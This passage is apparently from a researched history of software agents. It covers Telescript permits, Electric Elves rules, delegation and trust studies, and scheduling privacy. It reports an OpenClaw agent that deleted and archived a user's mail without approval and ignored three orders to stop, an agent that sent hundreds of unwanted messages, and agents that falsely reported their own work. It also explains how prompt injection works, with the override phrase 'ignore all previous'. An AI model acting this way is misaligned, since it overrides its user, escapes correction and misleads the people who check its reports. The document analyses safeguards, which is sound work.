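An agent also uses up things it can't restore, such as time and money, and Weld and Etzioni left open how to limit this. General Magic, an Apple spinoff, set such limits in Telescript, its system for programs that travelled between computers. A user's handheld device could send an agent to an airline's computer, for example, where it could book a flight and later check for delays while the handheld was disconnected. White (1996) explains in *Mobile Agent White Paper* that such agents needed limits because they ran unattended on machines where their users couldn't watch them.

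Each agent carried a permit, which it could read but not extend. The permit listed the instructions the agent could use, such as the one for creating other agents, and set a maximum lifetime, size and amount of computation. The Telescript software blocked any instruction that the permit did not include and destroyed any agent that exceeded one of its limits. An agent couldn't get around its permit by creating other agents, because they shared its allowance and could receive only capabilities that it had.

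The agent could receive permits from its user, from the operator of the place it was visiting, and from the operator of the surrounding part of the network. It could do only what all three allowed. If the user's permit allowed an hour and a shop's allowed ten minutes, the agent had ten minutes in the shop. The shop's limits no longer applied once the agent left.

An agent could also temporarily impose a stricter permit on itself. If it violated that permit, the software warned it instead of destroying it. White's sample program, a shopping agent that waits for a price to fall, limits itself to 90% of its time and computation while shopping. It keeps the other 10% for the return trip, so it can report back even if the shopping takes longer than expected.

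These limits protected computers better than they protected the user's interests. In General Magic's patent, White, Helgeson and Steedman write that the purpose of permits is to prevent unauthorized or accidental overuse of network resources. In another of White's examples, an agent orders a film and a pizza every Friday and charges them to the user's Visa card. It could order forty pizzas with very little computation, and none of the limits White lists would stop it.

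There is also little evidence of how permits worked in everyday use. AT&T launched a Telescript network called PersonaLink, but General Magic's devices did not sell and AT&T closed the network, according to *Back to the Future*, a Spellbound Productions retrospective by people who write as former General Magic staff.

### Rules that Friday's users wrote

The Electric Elves team let users write their own limits for their assistants. Scerri and colleagues reasoned that users often know better than a designer when they will answer a question and how good their answer will be. Few users could express that knowledge as probabilities and rewards, and an agent might need a great many decisions to learn it, so the team built a tool that let users describe situations and forbid them.

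Users could forbid or require Friday to reach a certain state or take a certain action. Some forbade any state in which a meeting started at noon, so that Friday would not move meetings into their lunch hour. Others specified circumstances in which Friday could only ask them what to do. For example, a user who would always answer when in the office at the time of a meeting could forbid Friday to decide alone then.

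Friday's planner, the Markov decision process described in the previous section, enforced these rules by working backwards. Suppose a user has forbidden meetings at noon, and has also forbidden Friday to tell colleagues to start without the user once it has announced a delay. (The second rule is invented but resembles a real one.) At 11:30 a meeting is about to begin and the user is missing. For simplicity, suppose Friday can only delay the meeting by 15 minutes or tell the others to start.

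If Friday delays and the user is still missing at 11:45, it has no permitted move. Another delay would put the meeting at noon, and starting without the user would break the second rule. The planner therefore forbids that situation too, along with the delay at 11:30 that could lead to it. Friday has to tell the others to start at 11:30, although neither rule mentions that time.

The result is the same even if the user has a 95% chance of arriving by 11:45, because the planner rejects any action that could lead to a forbidden state. It compares expected utilities only among the remaining actions. This makes the rules dependable, but a user can rule out a sensible action without realising it.

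Scerri and colleagues proved that if the planner marks a state as safe, Friday will break no forbidding rule from then on, provided it follows the planner's chosen actions. The proof groups states by the fewest steps in which they could lead to a violation. The planner marks states that break a rule immediately as forbidden. It also marks states one step away, because at least one of their possible successors breaks a rule, and the same reasoning applies to states further away. A state left unmarked therefore cannot lead to a violation. The extra computing time grows only in proportion to the number of rules. If a requirement conflicts with a prohibition, the prohibition wins, and the planner can identify the conflict so that Friday can tell the user.

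Pynadath and Tambe, two of the three researchers, had responded to Weld and Etzioni in a 2001 paper subtitled "A response to the call to arms". Weld and Etzioni had asked how to manage with incomplete information in a world that changes independently of the agent. Electric Elves could handle actions with uncertain results, provided that its model included every result that could occur. But the guarantee covered only the model. If Friday's sensors wrongly recorded a user as out of the office, Friday could follow its plan perfectly and still break the rule against deciding alone when the user was in the office.

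### Soft rules, hard rules and prompts

Maes made a related distinction between soft rules, which an agent's learning may override, and hard rules, which apply whatever the agent learns. A preference for afternoon meetings can be soft, because a user who keeps accepting morning meetings has probably changed their mind. A rule against deleting mail without permission should be hard, so the agent should keep asking even if the user approves fifty deletions in a row.

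In Telescript and Electric Elves, ordinary code applied the hard rules to every action. The user of a language-model agent can write a rule in plain English, which is much easier, but the rule becomes part of the text that the model reads. The model usually follows it. If it doesn't, the action goes ahead unless another part of the system blocks it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". At 6:00 one evening she asked the agent what it was doing, and she told it to stop in each of the next three minutes. It kept running commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option", to trash everything dated before 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted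 it. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident and describes the screenshots.

The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue explained that compaction had removed the instruction to wait. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

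Some retellings exaggerate the damage. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The agent told Yue that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

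The cause is not certain. Compaction would explain why the agent started without approval, but not why it ignored three new orders to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

When Yue asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply is weak evidence about what went wrong, because Yue's question had just repeated the instruction. The agent then added a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. It called this a hard rule, but in Maes's terms the rule is closer to a soft one, because it is still text that the model has to read and follow, even if a memory file may last longer than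 an old message.

Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read mail but not to delete it. If it had used a read-only login, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, regardless of what the agent had forgotten.

### Instructions from strangers

Yue's agent apparently lost a real instruction. With prompt injection, the agent obeys a stranger's instruction instead.

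This could not have happened to CAP, which only looked for patterns in past meetings. If a visitor had written "cancel all other meetings" in a calendar entry, CAP would have had no way to treat those words as an order. At worst, a malicious entry might have made a later default slightly less accurate.

A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email in the same input, and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would be much less useful, because a user may well tell it to do what Anna asks in her latest message. The agent then has to follow Anna's request to move a meeting, but not a request for a copy of the user's contacts that appears lower down, in text she forwarded from someone else.

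If an attack by email succeeds, the attacker can use whatever access the agent has. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that this can happen even if only the user can message the agent, because the agent also reads emails, attachments and web pages.

Newer models resist such attacks better. OpenClaw cites a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and Google have since replaced both models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harm that the user could have noticed at the time.

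Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem when attackers can keep trying. If 200 malicious emails each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 63%. OpenClaw also cites published results in which attackers who had adapted to the best defences succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### Safeguards that vendors documented in 2026

OpenClaw therefore recommends a good model as the first safeguard, with enforced limits behind it for anything the user could not bear to lose. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* describes a similar division. NVIDIA's product NemoClaw surrounds OpenClaw with restrictions on files, network connections and login details, and leaves OpenClaw to look for malicious instructions in the text. These are some of the main safeguards:

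| Safeguard | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Look for common phrases such as "ignore all previous" | An attacker can use other words |
| Labels on outside text | Show the model which text came from an email or web page | The model may obey the text anyway |
| A separate reader agent | Summarises mail for the main agent but has no tools that could do harm | The summary may repeat the planted instruction |
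| Restricted tools | Remove abilities such as running commands or browsing the web | An attacker may misuse the remaining tools |
| A sandbox | Runs commands in an isolated part of the computer | The agent can still harm online accounts it has access to |

The first two measures make the model less likely to act on a planted instruction, and the last two limit what the model can do if it acts on one. The reader agent does some of both, but it works only if the user sets it up carefully. OpenClaw's Gmail connection starts a separate conversation for each message, but this doesn't remove the agent's access to tools or files. By default, any agent in the system can also send messages to any other. A user who wants a reader agent to be harmless has to restrict both its access to tools and files and its ability to message other agents.

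Many users will presumably keep the default settings, which are permissive. OpenClaw intentionally lets a personal assistant with one trusted user run commands on the host computer without asking for approval. Its policy of refusing when nobody can answer an approval request matters only once the user has turned approvals on. OpenClaw also advises people to start with the least access that works and add more as they gain confidence. Yue's experience shows a weakness in this advice, because weeks of success on a small inbox gave Yue confidence without testing what happened when a conversation became too long.

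Being able to undo an agent's actions helps when a permission turns out to be too broad. Weld and Etzioni's agent copied a file to tape before deleting it so that the deletion could be undone. Scerri and colleagues suggested as future work that an agent could make a decision and let the user reverse it. Archived email is easy to recover, and deleted email usually stays in the trash for a while, so Yue's losses may have been temporary. Sending a message is harder to undo. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, also describes an engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages from his iMessage account. An agent that is allowed to file mail freely should therefore have stricter limits on sending it.

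### Limits and usefulness

The strongest argument against strict limits is that they remove the abilities people want from these agents. OpenClaw's website advertises that it clears inboxes, sends email, manages calendars and checks people in for flights. Willison (2026) noted in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the project had over 114,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old. He also considered it the current project most likely to cause a disaster, because of prompt injection. CAP was much safer, but it could do only one small job. OpenClaw's recommended secure configuration starts with commands, automation and file access turned off, so the agent can do little more than exchange messages until the user turns some of them back on.

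Spellbound Productions replies that Telescript proved that autonomy and safety are compatible. Telescript's history can't support that strong a claim, because its network closed. Telescript's agents were also easier to limit than language-model agents, which make up their procedures as they go along, because a programmer had written each Telescript agent's procedure in advance.

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint is better than a list of permitted actions, because the list rules out everything that nobody thought of, while the constraint allows anything that keeps the protected condition true. But their planner needed a complete description of every action's effects, and no such description exists for an agent that can write its own commands. Banning one command that deletes files still leaves the agent many other ways to delete them. OpenClaw warns that one of its lists of banned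 commands compares only exact names and does not examine the text of what the agent runs. A limit on the file store or the mail account is more reliable, because it applies whichever command the agent uses.

Such a limit need not make the agent worse at understanding requests. With permission only to read emails, Yue's agent could have judged just as well which ones were worth keeping. Yue could then have let it delete the emails on an agreed list. This resembles the temporary permit of White's shopping agent and would have added one step for Yue.

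Limiting an agent's permissions causes more problems when nobody can predict what a job will require. An agent arranging a trip may discover halfway through that the only suitable hotel requires a deposit. If its permissions don't cover payments, it has to stop and ask, and people who answer many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. If the user allows payments at the start, an instruction planted on a hotel's website could cause the agent to spend the user's money. A spending cap limits that loss without stopping the agent at every deposit, but the user still has to choose an amount before knowing what the trip will cost.

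## Trust and the work of supervision

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can waste on a hotel, but the user still has to check whether it booked a good one. Checking takes the time and attention that people hope to save by delegating. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a post in which a user describes watching an agent so closely that the job takes several times longer than doing it by hand.

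### What delegation costs

Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis's *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997) drew on research about human managers. Managers often avoid delegating, partly because it creates new work. They have to judge whether the other person is competent, explain the job, monitor its progress and live with some anxiety about the result.

Suppose arranging a trip by hand takes 30 minutes, while explaining it to an assistant takes 5 and checking the bookings takes 8. One trip in five still goes wrong and takes 40 minutes to sort out, which adds an average of 8 minutes per trip. Delegating therefore takes 21 minutes per trip, 9 fewer than arranging it by hand. If the user stops checking and twice as many trips go wrong, the average repair time rises from 8 minutes to 16, which cancels out the 8 minutes saved by not checking.

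Language models have greatly reduced the work of explaining, but not the work of checking. A person still needs an hour or more to read a forty-page report that an agent may have written in ten minutes.

Milewski and Lewis distinguished controls that people can use before, during and after a delegated task. Most of the safeguards in this history fit that division:

| When | Early assistants | Language-model agents |
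|---|---|---|
| Before | Confidence thresholds, rules for Friday | Approving a plan, restricting permissions |
| During | Friday's questions to its user | Approval prompts, interrupting the agent |
| After | The MIT agent's list of what it had done alone | Reviewing changed files or sent messages |

These controls are meant to produce calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the agent's reliability. Users who trust an agent too much miss its mistakes, while those who trust it too little redo work that was already right. Calibrated trust in a poor agent is low, so it is sensible to check everything the agent does, although the user might do better without it.

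### Shneiderman's and Maes's arguments

Shneiderman's best argument in his 1997 debate with Maes was that people trust an interface because they can predict it. Studies of cockpits and nuclear control rooms had found that operators switched off an automatic system when they were unsure what it would do, so they might lose its help in an emergency. Shneiderman also concluded that people in an emergency can only do what they have rehearsed.

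Shneiderman also argued that people who hand over a search to an agent lose the chance to notice things they weren't looking for. The Maryland group had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by days until a decision on their treatment. The researchers first took some odd yellow lines on the plot for a bug, but the lines represented groups of young people whom police in one county had brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. A program that only looked for late decisions would not have reported this pattern.

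Maes replied that even a perfect interface leaves the user with the work. Even if a car had an ideal interface for repairing its engine, someone would still have to do the repair, and Maes would rather pay a mechanic. The web was also too large, disorganised and changeable to lay out on a screen like a collection of films. Kasbah, one of the MIT group's projects, let people create agents to sell second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could take a minute to tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months, which is longer than most people would haggle over a used CD themselves.

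This is a good argument for delegating when mistakes do little harm, and Maes set a similar limit. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes answered that the group had chosen problems where an error matters little, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Many agents in 2026 take on tasks where a mistake can do much more harm, such as emailing a client.

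Both speakers made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman granted "half a point" on software that adapts to its user, provided the adaptation stays below the surface. When someone saves a file, for example, the computer makes complicated choices about where to put it on the disk, but the user always gets the same file back. A car engine likewise adjusts to the temperature, but the accelerator still does what the driver expects.

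Maxims, the MIT email agent, could partly meet this condition because its learning method, though hidden, produced a simple ranking of messages. A language-model agent has more trouble meeting it because it composes a new series of steps for each job, and the user has to predict those steps.

Shneiderman also rejected human relationships as a model for interfaces, a fair objection to relying too much on research about managers. A manager can assume that someone who writes excellent reports can also book a train ticket. Users have much less reason to make that assumption about software, so they may have to judge an agent's competence separately for each kind of job.

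Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about responsibility than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman objected that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why this was a special problem for agents. One reason it is a special problem is that a user of direct manipulation has just chosen the action, whereas a user of an agent may have to find out what it did. This makes supervision more important for agents. Shneiderman complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic.

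### Explanations and unexpected improvements

The Electric Elves team later saw why predictability matters in daily use. Some users were unsettled when learning changed their agent's behaviour without warning, even if the new behaviour was better. Users plan around what an agent usually does. Some people had started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent, Friday, moved their meeting, and an improvement to Friday could make that habit pointless without their knowing.

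Language-model agents change more abruptly than earlier assistants did, because a vendor can replace the model or a default setting overnight. Good results with one version are therefore weaker evidence of how the next will perform. The users who complained when Claude Code began answering its own questions after 60 seconds had learned to rely on it to wait for their answers.

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) examined what makes people trust an adaptive agent, which few researchers had studied. They interviewed test users of CALO, the large DARPA-funded assistant, and identified eight themes. Some users felt ignored when they told CALO something and saw no effect. Users also wanted to know where its information came from and how it had reached a result, and they wanted to verify its work before letting it act alone. Glass and colleagues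 concluded that explanations could address most of these concerns.

The interviews are good evidence of what bothered people who had worked with a complicated prototype, but weaker evidence that explanations would lead to calibrated trust, because people may find an explanation reassuring whether or not the agent is right. Explanations improve calibration only if users trust the agent less when its reasons are bad.

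How the software produces an explanation also matters. CALO's developers built a component that recorded formal justifications for the assistant's actions and converted them into readable answers. The MIT meeting agent could point to the past invitation on which it had based a suggestion. In both cases, the explanation came from the information the program had used. A language model can write a much more fluent explanation, but that explanation may misstate what the agent did. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues found in Reddit posts, 10.3% were false reports about the agent's own actions. One agent, for example, reported updating 15 files when it had left one of them unfinished.

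### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

People might avoid some of these problems by reading an agent's plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model even then, and did six everyday jobs in a simulation. The study split participants into four groups of about equal size. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could check and correct each step as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

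The agent's original plans were good for three jobs and flawed for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one counted as calibrated trust.

| Job | Original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, by group | Correct results with no user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
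| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 75–85% | 6% |

In the two groups that could not edit the plans, participants' trust was calibrated about 50% of the time. Half of the plans were good, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have done equally well. Participants were evidently not telling good plans from bad ones.

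The last column makes some of their mistakes easier to understand. The agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite its flawed plan, so people who trusted that plan were mostly right about the outcome. The currency plan failed because it put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step and left one out. A tutorial explained this rule, but even a careful reader could easily forget it.

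The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Its plan was good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants with no control over the agent, only 37% judged correctly whether to trust the result. Approving a good plan therefore gave them little protection against mistakes in carrying it out.

Neither kind of control significantly improved calibration overall. Editing helped a little with the currency plan, but it made all three good plans worse on average. Checking each step was more useful for the trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. The extra control also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence.

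These results complicate the case for asking people about plans instead of individual commands. Claude Code's users often reject its plans, so they clearly read them. They also probably understand their own projects better than the participants understood a simulated bank. But frequent rejections do not prove they reject the right plans. He and colleagues suggest that an agent could first run the whole job in a simulation, so people could judge the plan and its outcome together.

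### What people want to approve

If people cannot reliably spot mistakes in advance, they might at least know which actions they want to check. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw for five jobs, with invented documents and a test email account. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents that act on a user's behalf. They rated each job on scales from 1 to 5, and these were the averages:

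| Job | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking for confirmation. An email reaches another person and cannot be recalled. The students wanted control before an action that they could not correct afterwards, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. Their demand for approval did not depend only on the stakes. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting.

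Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well. The clearest example is awkward for designers because the agent had followed its instructions. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Some users apparently treat an order to take an action like this as permission to prepare it, and expect to give final permission later. Eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file during the scheduling job without mentioning it.

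The email was also the least successful job, so the lower trust may partly reflect the quality of the work. The researchers acknowledge that it differed from the other jobs in several ways, and that they can't say which mattered most. The result for approval is stronger, because the students wanted the agent to ask for approval significantly more for the email than for any other job. But they said this after sending one email. People who have approved several hundred may feel differently, and may no longer read the emails they approve.

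A study of behaviour is less reassuring. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a website for managing posts, user accounts and permissions, and gave 73 undergraduates the same 16 tasks in the same order. Of these students, 23 used only the ordinary pages, 25 could also use an AI assistant, and 25 were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. After the assistant made a change, the website showed students the relevant page so they could check the result.

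There was no statistically significant difference in how often students used the assistant for different operations, although the researchers had expected them to use it less for riskier ones. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting records, 0.39 for reading them, 0.35 for creating them and 0.25 for updating them. Individual differences mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in how often students used the assistant. Even in the group told to rely on it, some students hardly did.

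The assistant reduced the work of operating the website. Students averaged 10.0 clicks per task without it, 8.1 when they could choose whether to use it, and 5.7 when told to rely on it. They did not finish significantly faster. Measured time savings need a fuller comparison across systems.

The students in the two studies may have had similar attitudes to risk. Both groups had little to lose, since Dizon and colleagues' participants were deleting test records as the task required, and no real professor was waiting for an email from the participants in Pochampally and colleagues' study. But Pochampally and colleagues' participants were reporting how they felt about the action. People can want more control over risky actions and still delegate them when the assistant is convenient. Dizon and colleagues recommend that designers build previews, confirmations and ways to undo changes into the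 agent's side of the interface, because users may not take more care with risky actions on their own. Their study counted messages, which doesn't show whether students worded a deletion more carefully than a search, so the students may still have taken the risk into account.

### Failures that users have to notice

Both experiments lasted an hour or less for most people. To find out what goes wrong in ordinary use, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts that members of eight Reddit communities published between January 2025 and June 2026, many of them about programming. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled delegated work differently from what its user expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15.4% of failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from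 the expected or agreed course (11.5%).

People post about what annoys or surprises them, so those percentages do not show how often each failure happens. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios describing five types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious and the hardest to notice, and considered unnecessary requests for permission a minor problem.

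Some of the link between how serious a failure is and how hard it is to notice may come from the way people judge seriousness, since a hidden failure can do more damage before anyone stops it. Either way, the link is a problem for supervision, because a user may spend a lot of time correcting visible annoyances and still miss the failures that matter most.

Users also remember failures poorly, so their general impression of an agent is an unreliable record of how well it works. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure in delegated work. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but when the researchers later described this behavior to 16 of them, 13 said they had experienced it.

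People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it could happen. They were also 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that the failure is manageable, or they may have become used to it. The survey also covered only people who use agents often, so it missed anyone who had stopped using them after a bad failure. And users can report only the failures they noticed, which helps explain why people who had experienced these failures thought they were easy to notice.

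One respondent learned something useful from an agent that exceeded its task. The respondent discarded the changes, redid the work by hand and began to review the actual changes to files before accepting them, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Overall, however, people who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose new instructions or more manual checking, while people who only imagined one were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. New instructions are quick to write, but the agent may ignore them, as it may have ignored the earlier ones, so the people who only imagined a failure sometimes proposed the more dependable solution.

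Mittal and colleagues recommend help with supervision at the same three stages as Milewski and Lewis, apparently without drawing on their work:

- **Before the task**, a trial run could show how the agent has interpreted the request.
- **During the task**, the interface could group actions by goal, so that users don't have to read a long log in order of time.
- **After the task**, screenshots or a short replay could show what happened independently of the agent's own report.

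They have not tested these proposals. The last one looks the most promising, because it deals with false reports directly, and a screenshot takes much less time to check than a log. It works best for errors a person can recognise at a glance, such as a booking with the wrong date.

### Calibrated trust or habit

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's *Users will have less difficulty accepting agents*, Maes said, "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." The MIT meeting agent's adjustable confidence threshold allowed trust to grow gradually. In another 1995 remark, also recorded by Elon University, Maes said that agents would always make mistakes and that anyone who delegates to a person or a program gives up some accuracy.

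The remark about earning trust was about getting people to accept agents. People can accept an agent more readily after each uneventful week, even if it is no more reliable. To calibrate their trust, they also have to learn how often it is wrong.

The MIT design was well suited to that. While the agent only made suggestions, the user still decided how to answer each invitation, so every wrong suggestion was visible at almost no extra cost. If the agent were wrong 3% of the time, it would make 100 correct suggestions in a row only about 5% of the time. A user who had seen such a run would have good reason to let the agent answer similar invitations alone. (The user would still have to be deciding independently, and not just accepting whatever the agent suggested.)

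Someone who asks a language-model agent for a report or a computer program usually has no answer of their own to compare it with. Suppose an agent fails in 4% of its jobs and the user notices a quarter of the failures. In 200 jobs the agent fails about eight times and the user sees two of those failures, so the agent seems to be 99% reliable. The user relaxes and begins to notice only one failure in eight. In the next 200 jobs the user sees one failure and concludes that the agent has improved, although it has not changed.

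The available evidence fits this pattern better than it fits steady calibration. In the planning experiment, He and colleagues found that people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct. People more familiar with such systems also trusted the agent more, but their calibration was not measurably different. Claude Code's more experienced users let it act without approval more often, and Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Summer Yue let an agent work on a real inbox after weeks of good results on a small one.

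Some evidence points the other way. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, which may mean they supervise it more closely. The students who used OpenClaw wanted much more control over an email than over a file search, so even beginners trust an agent more with some tasks than with others. But none of these studies followed the same users for months and compared their trust with the agent's actual error rate, which would be the best test of Maes's idea.

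On present evidence, handing work to an agent gradually mostly makes users rely on it out of habit, unless something regularly shows them its mistakes. One solution is to check randomly chosen jobs thoroughly, and to keep doing so even when things seem to be going well. The choice should be random because people otherwise tend to check the jobs that already look suspicious. With a 4% failure rate, 20 such checks have a 56% chance of finding at least one failure, and 100 have a 98% chance. A user who checks one job in ten would need 1,000 jobs to reach 100 checks, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. A company could reach 100 much sooner by pooling the checks of all its staff. It would need to keep separate records for each kind of job, because a long run of successful file searches would otherwise make the agent look safe to send email.

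## Privacy, manners and bargaining with other people

Random checks protect the user who runs them, but not the people the agent writes to, most of whom never chose to deal with it. When a Friday agent in Electric Elves wrongly cancelled a research group's weekly meeting, everybody in the group lost the meeting, whether or not they trusted the agent. An agent also handles information about the people it writes to, including their messages, when they are free and what its user thinks of them.

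### What Electric Elves revealed

Friday agents shared their users' whereabouts so that colleagues could find each other. The Electric Elves team later described what this had exposed. GPS data showed that one user was having breakfast in a café. The system also reported that another man was in his office when he had the lights off and the door locked, presumably because he wanted to be left alone.

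Neither fact was much of a secret. Anyone in the café could have seen the first user eating, but colleagues at the institute would not normally have known, and they were the people most likely to wonder why somebody was not at work yet. The man in the dark office had in effect told his colleagues he was unavailable, and an accurate report of his location undid that.

Two other leaks revealed how people ranked one another. A record of meetings showed that a senior researcher was late for students but not for senior colleagues. A student kept waiting once would not have discovered this, because the pattern appears only across many meetings. Ratings of people's importance also leaked. A good human secretary has some idea of whose meetings can be moved, but doesn't usually record it as a number that a colleague might see.

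In these leaks, accurate information reached the wrong people, so better technology would not have prevented them. More accurate sensors would have revealed more people's locations.

### Whose preferred time wins

Agents that arrange meetings with each other can use ratings of importance. Kozierok and Maes designed the MIT meeting agent to negotiate a time in two rounds of messages. The initiator's agent first asks the other agents when their users are free, and keeps the slots that suit everyone, or at least everyone who has to attend. It then asks each agent to rate those slots for its user, from 0 to 100, and to rate the importance of each other participant, from −100 to 100. An agent rates a slot by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation for that time.

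The initiator's agent combines the answers into one number for each time t:

convenience(t) = Σᵢ [rᵢ(t) × Σⱼ qⱼᵢ]

Here rᵢ(t) is person i's rating of time t, and qⱼᵢ is the importance that person j assigns to person i. The inner sum is person i's weight, which is the total importance that everyone else assigns to them. People can't add to their own weight, because qᵢᵢ is always zero. The agent suggests the time with the highest total.

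Suppose that a professor is meeting two students. Each student rates the professor's importance at 90, and everybody rates each student at 20. The ratings are invented:

| Person | Weight | 9:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 90 + 90 = 180 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| First student | 20 + 20 = 40 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Second student | 20 + 20 = 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Total if everyone counts equally | – | 160 | 220 | 100 |
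| Convenience by the formula | – | 6,400 | 14,400 | 18,000 |

The formula chooses 16:00, which is the worst time for both students and would have the lowest total if everyone counted equally. Equal weights would put the meeting at 13:00, which suits both students and is tolerable for the professor. Many offices do favor senior people in this way, and an assistant that ignored rank would soon embarrass its user. But the professor's extra weight came from the students' own ratings, and they may never have seen the calculation.

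The formula also depends on honest ratings. If the first student's agent rated the professor at 0 instead of 90, the professor's weight would fall to 90. The total for 16:00 would drop to 9,000 and the total for 13:00 to 10,800, so the students would get their lunchtime meeting. Someone whose colleagues rate them below zero on balance has a negative weight, so the formula favours the times that suit that person least.

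To make the calculation, the initiator's agent has to collect every participant's opinion of every other participant. In the example, the professor's agent might learn that a student had rated the professor 0. Electric Elves later leaked this kind of information. In their published test, Kozierok and Maes measured how well the agents predicted their invented users' responses, but not whether real people would accept the times the formula picked.

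### Privacy loss in negotiation

The MIT design gives one agent everyone's free times. Separate agents can instead work out a time among themselves without a central scheduler, and researchers often defended this approach as better for privacy. Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues at the University of Southern California, including Milind Tambe of the Electric Elves team, tested that assumption in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* (2005).

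Maheswaran and colleagues measured privacy by what one agent knows about another user. Suppose a meeting could be at 9:00 or 16:00, and each user either likes or dislikes each time, giving four possible combinations of preferences. At first, an agent considers all four equally likely, then it rules some out as messages arrive. A user's privacy from each observer is scored from 1, when the observer has learned nothing, to 0, when the observer knows the user's exact preferences. Each of three users has two observers, so the group has six units of privacy to lose.

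With a central scheduler, B and C send all their preferences to A and learn nothing in return, so the group loses two of its six units of privacy, or 1/3. In OptAPO, a method for separate agents, each agent begins by exchanging information with every agent it is directly linked to. In the example, A learns about B and C, and both of them learn about A, so the group loses four units, or 2/3, and the agents may reveal more later. In a group of n people, a central scheduler loses only 1/n of the total, because everyone else reveals their preferences to one person instead of several.

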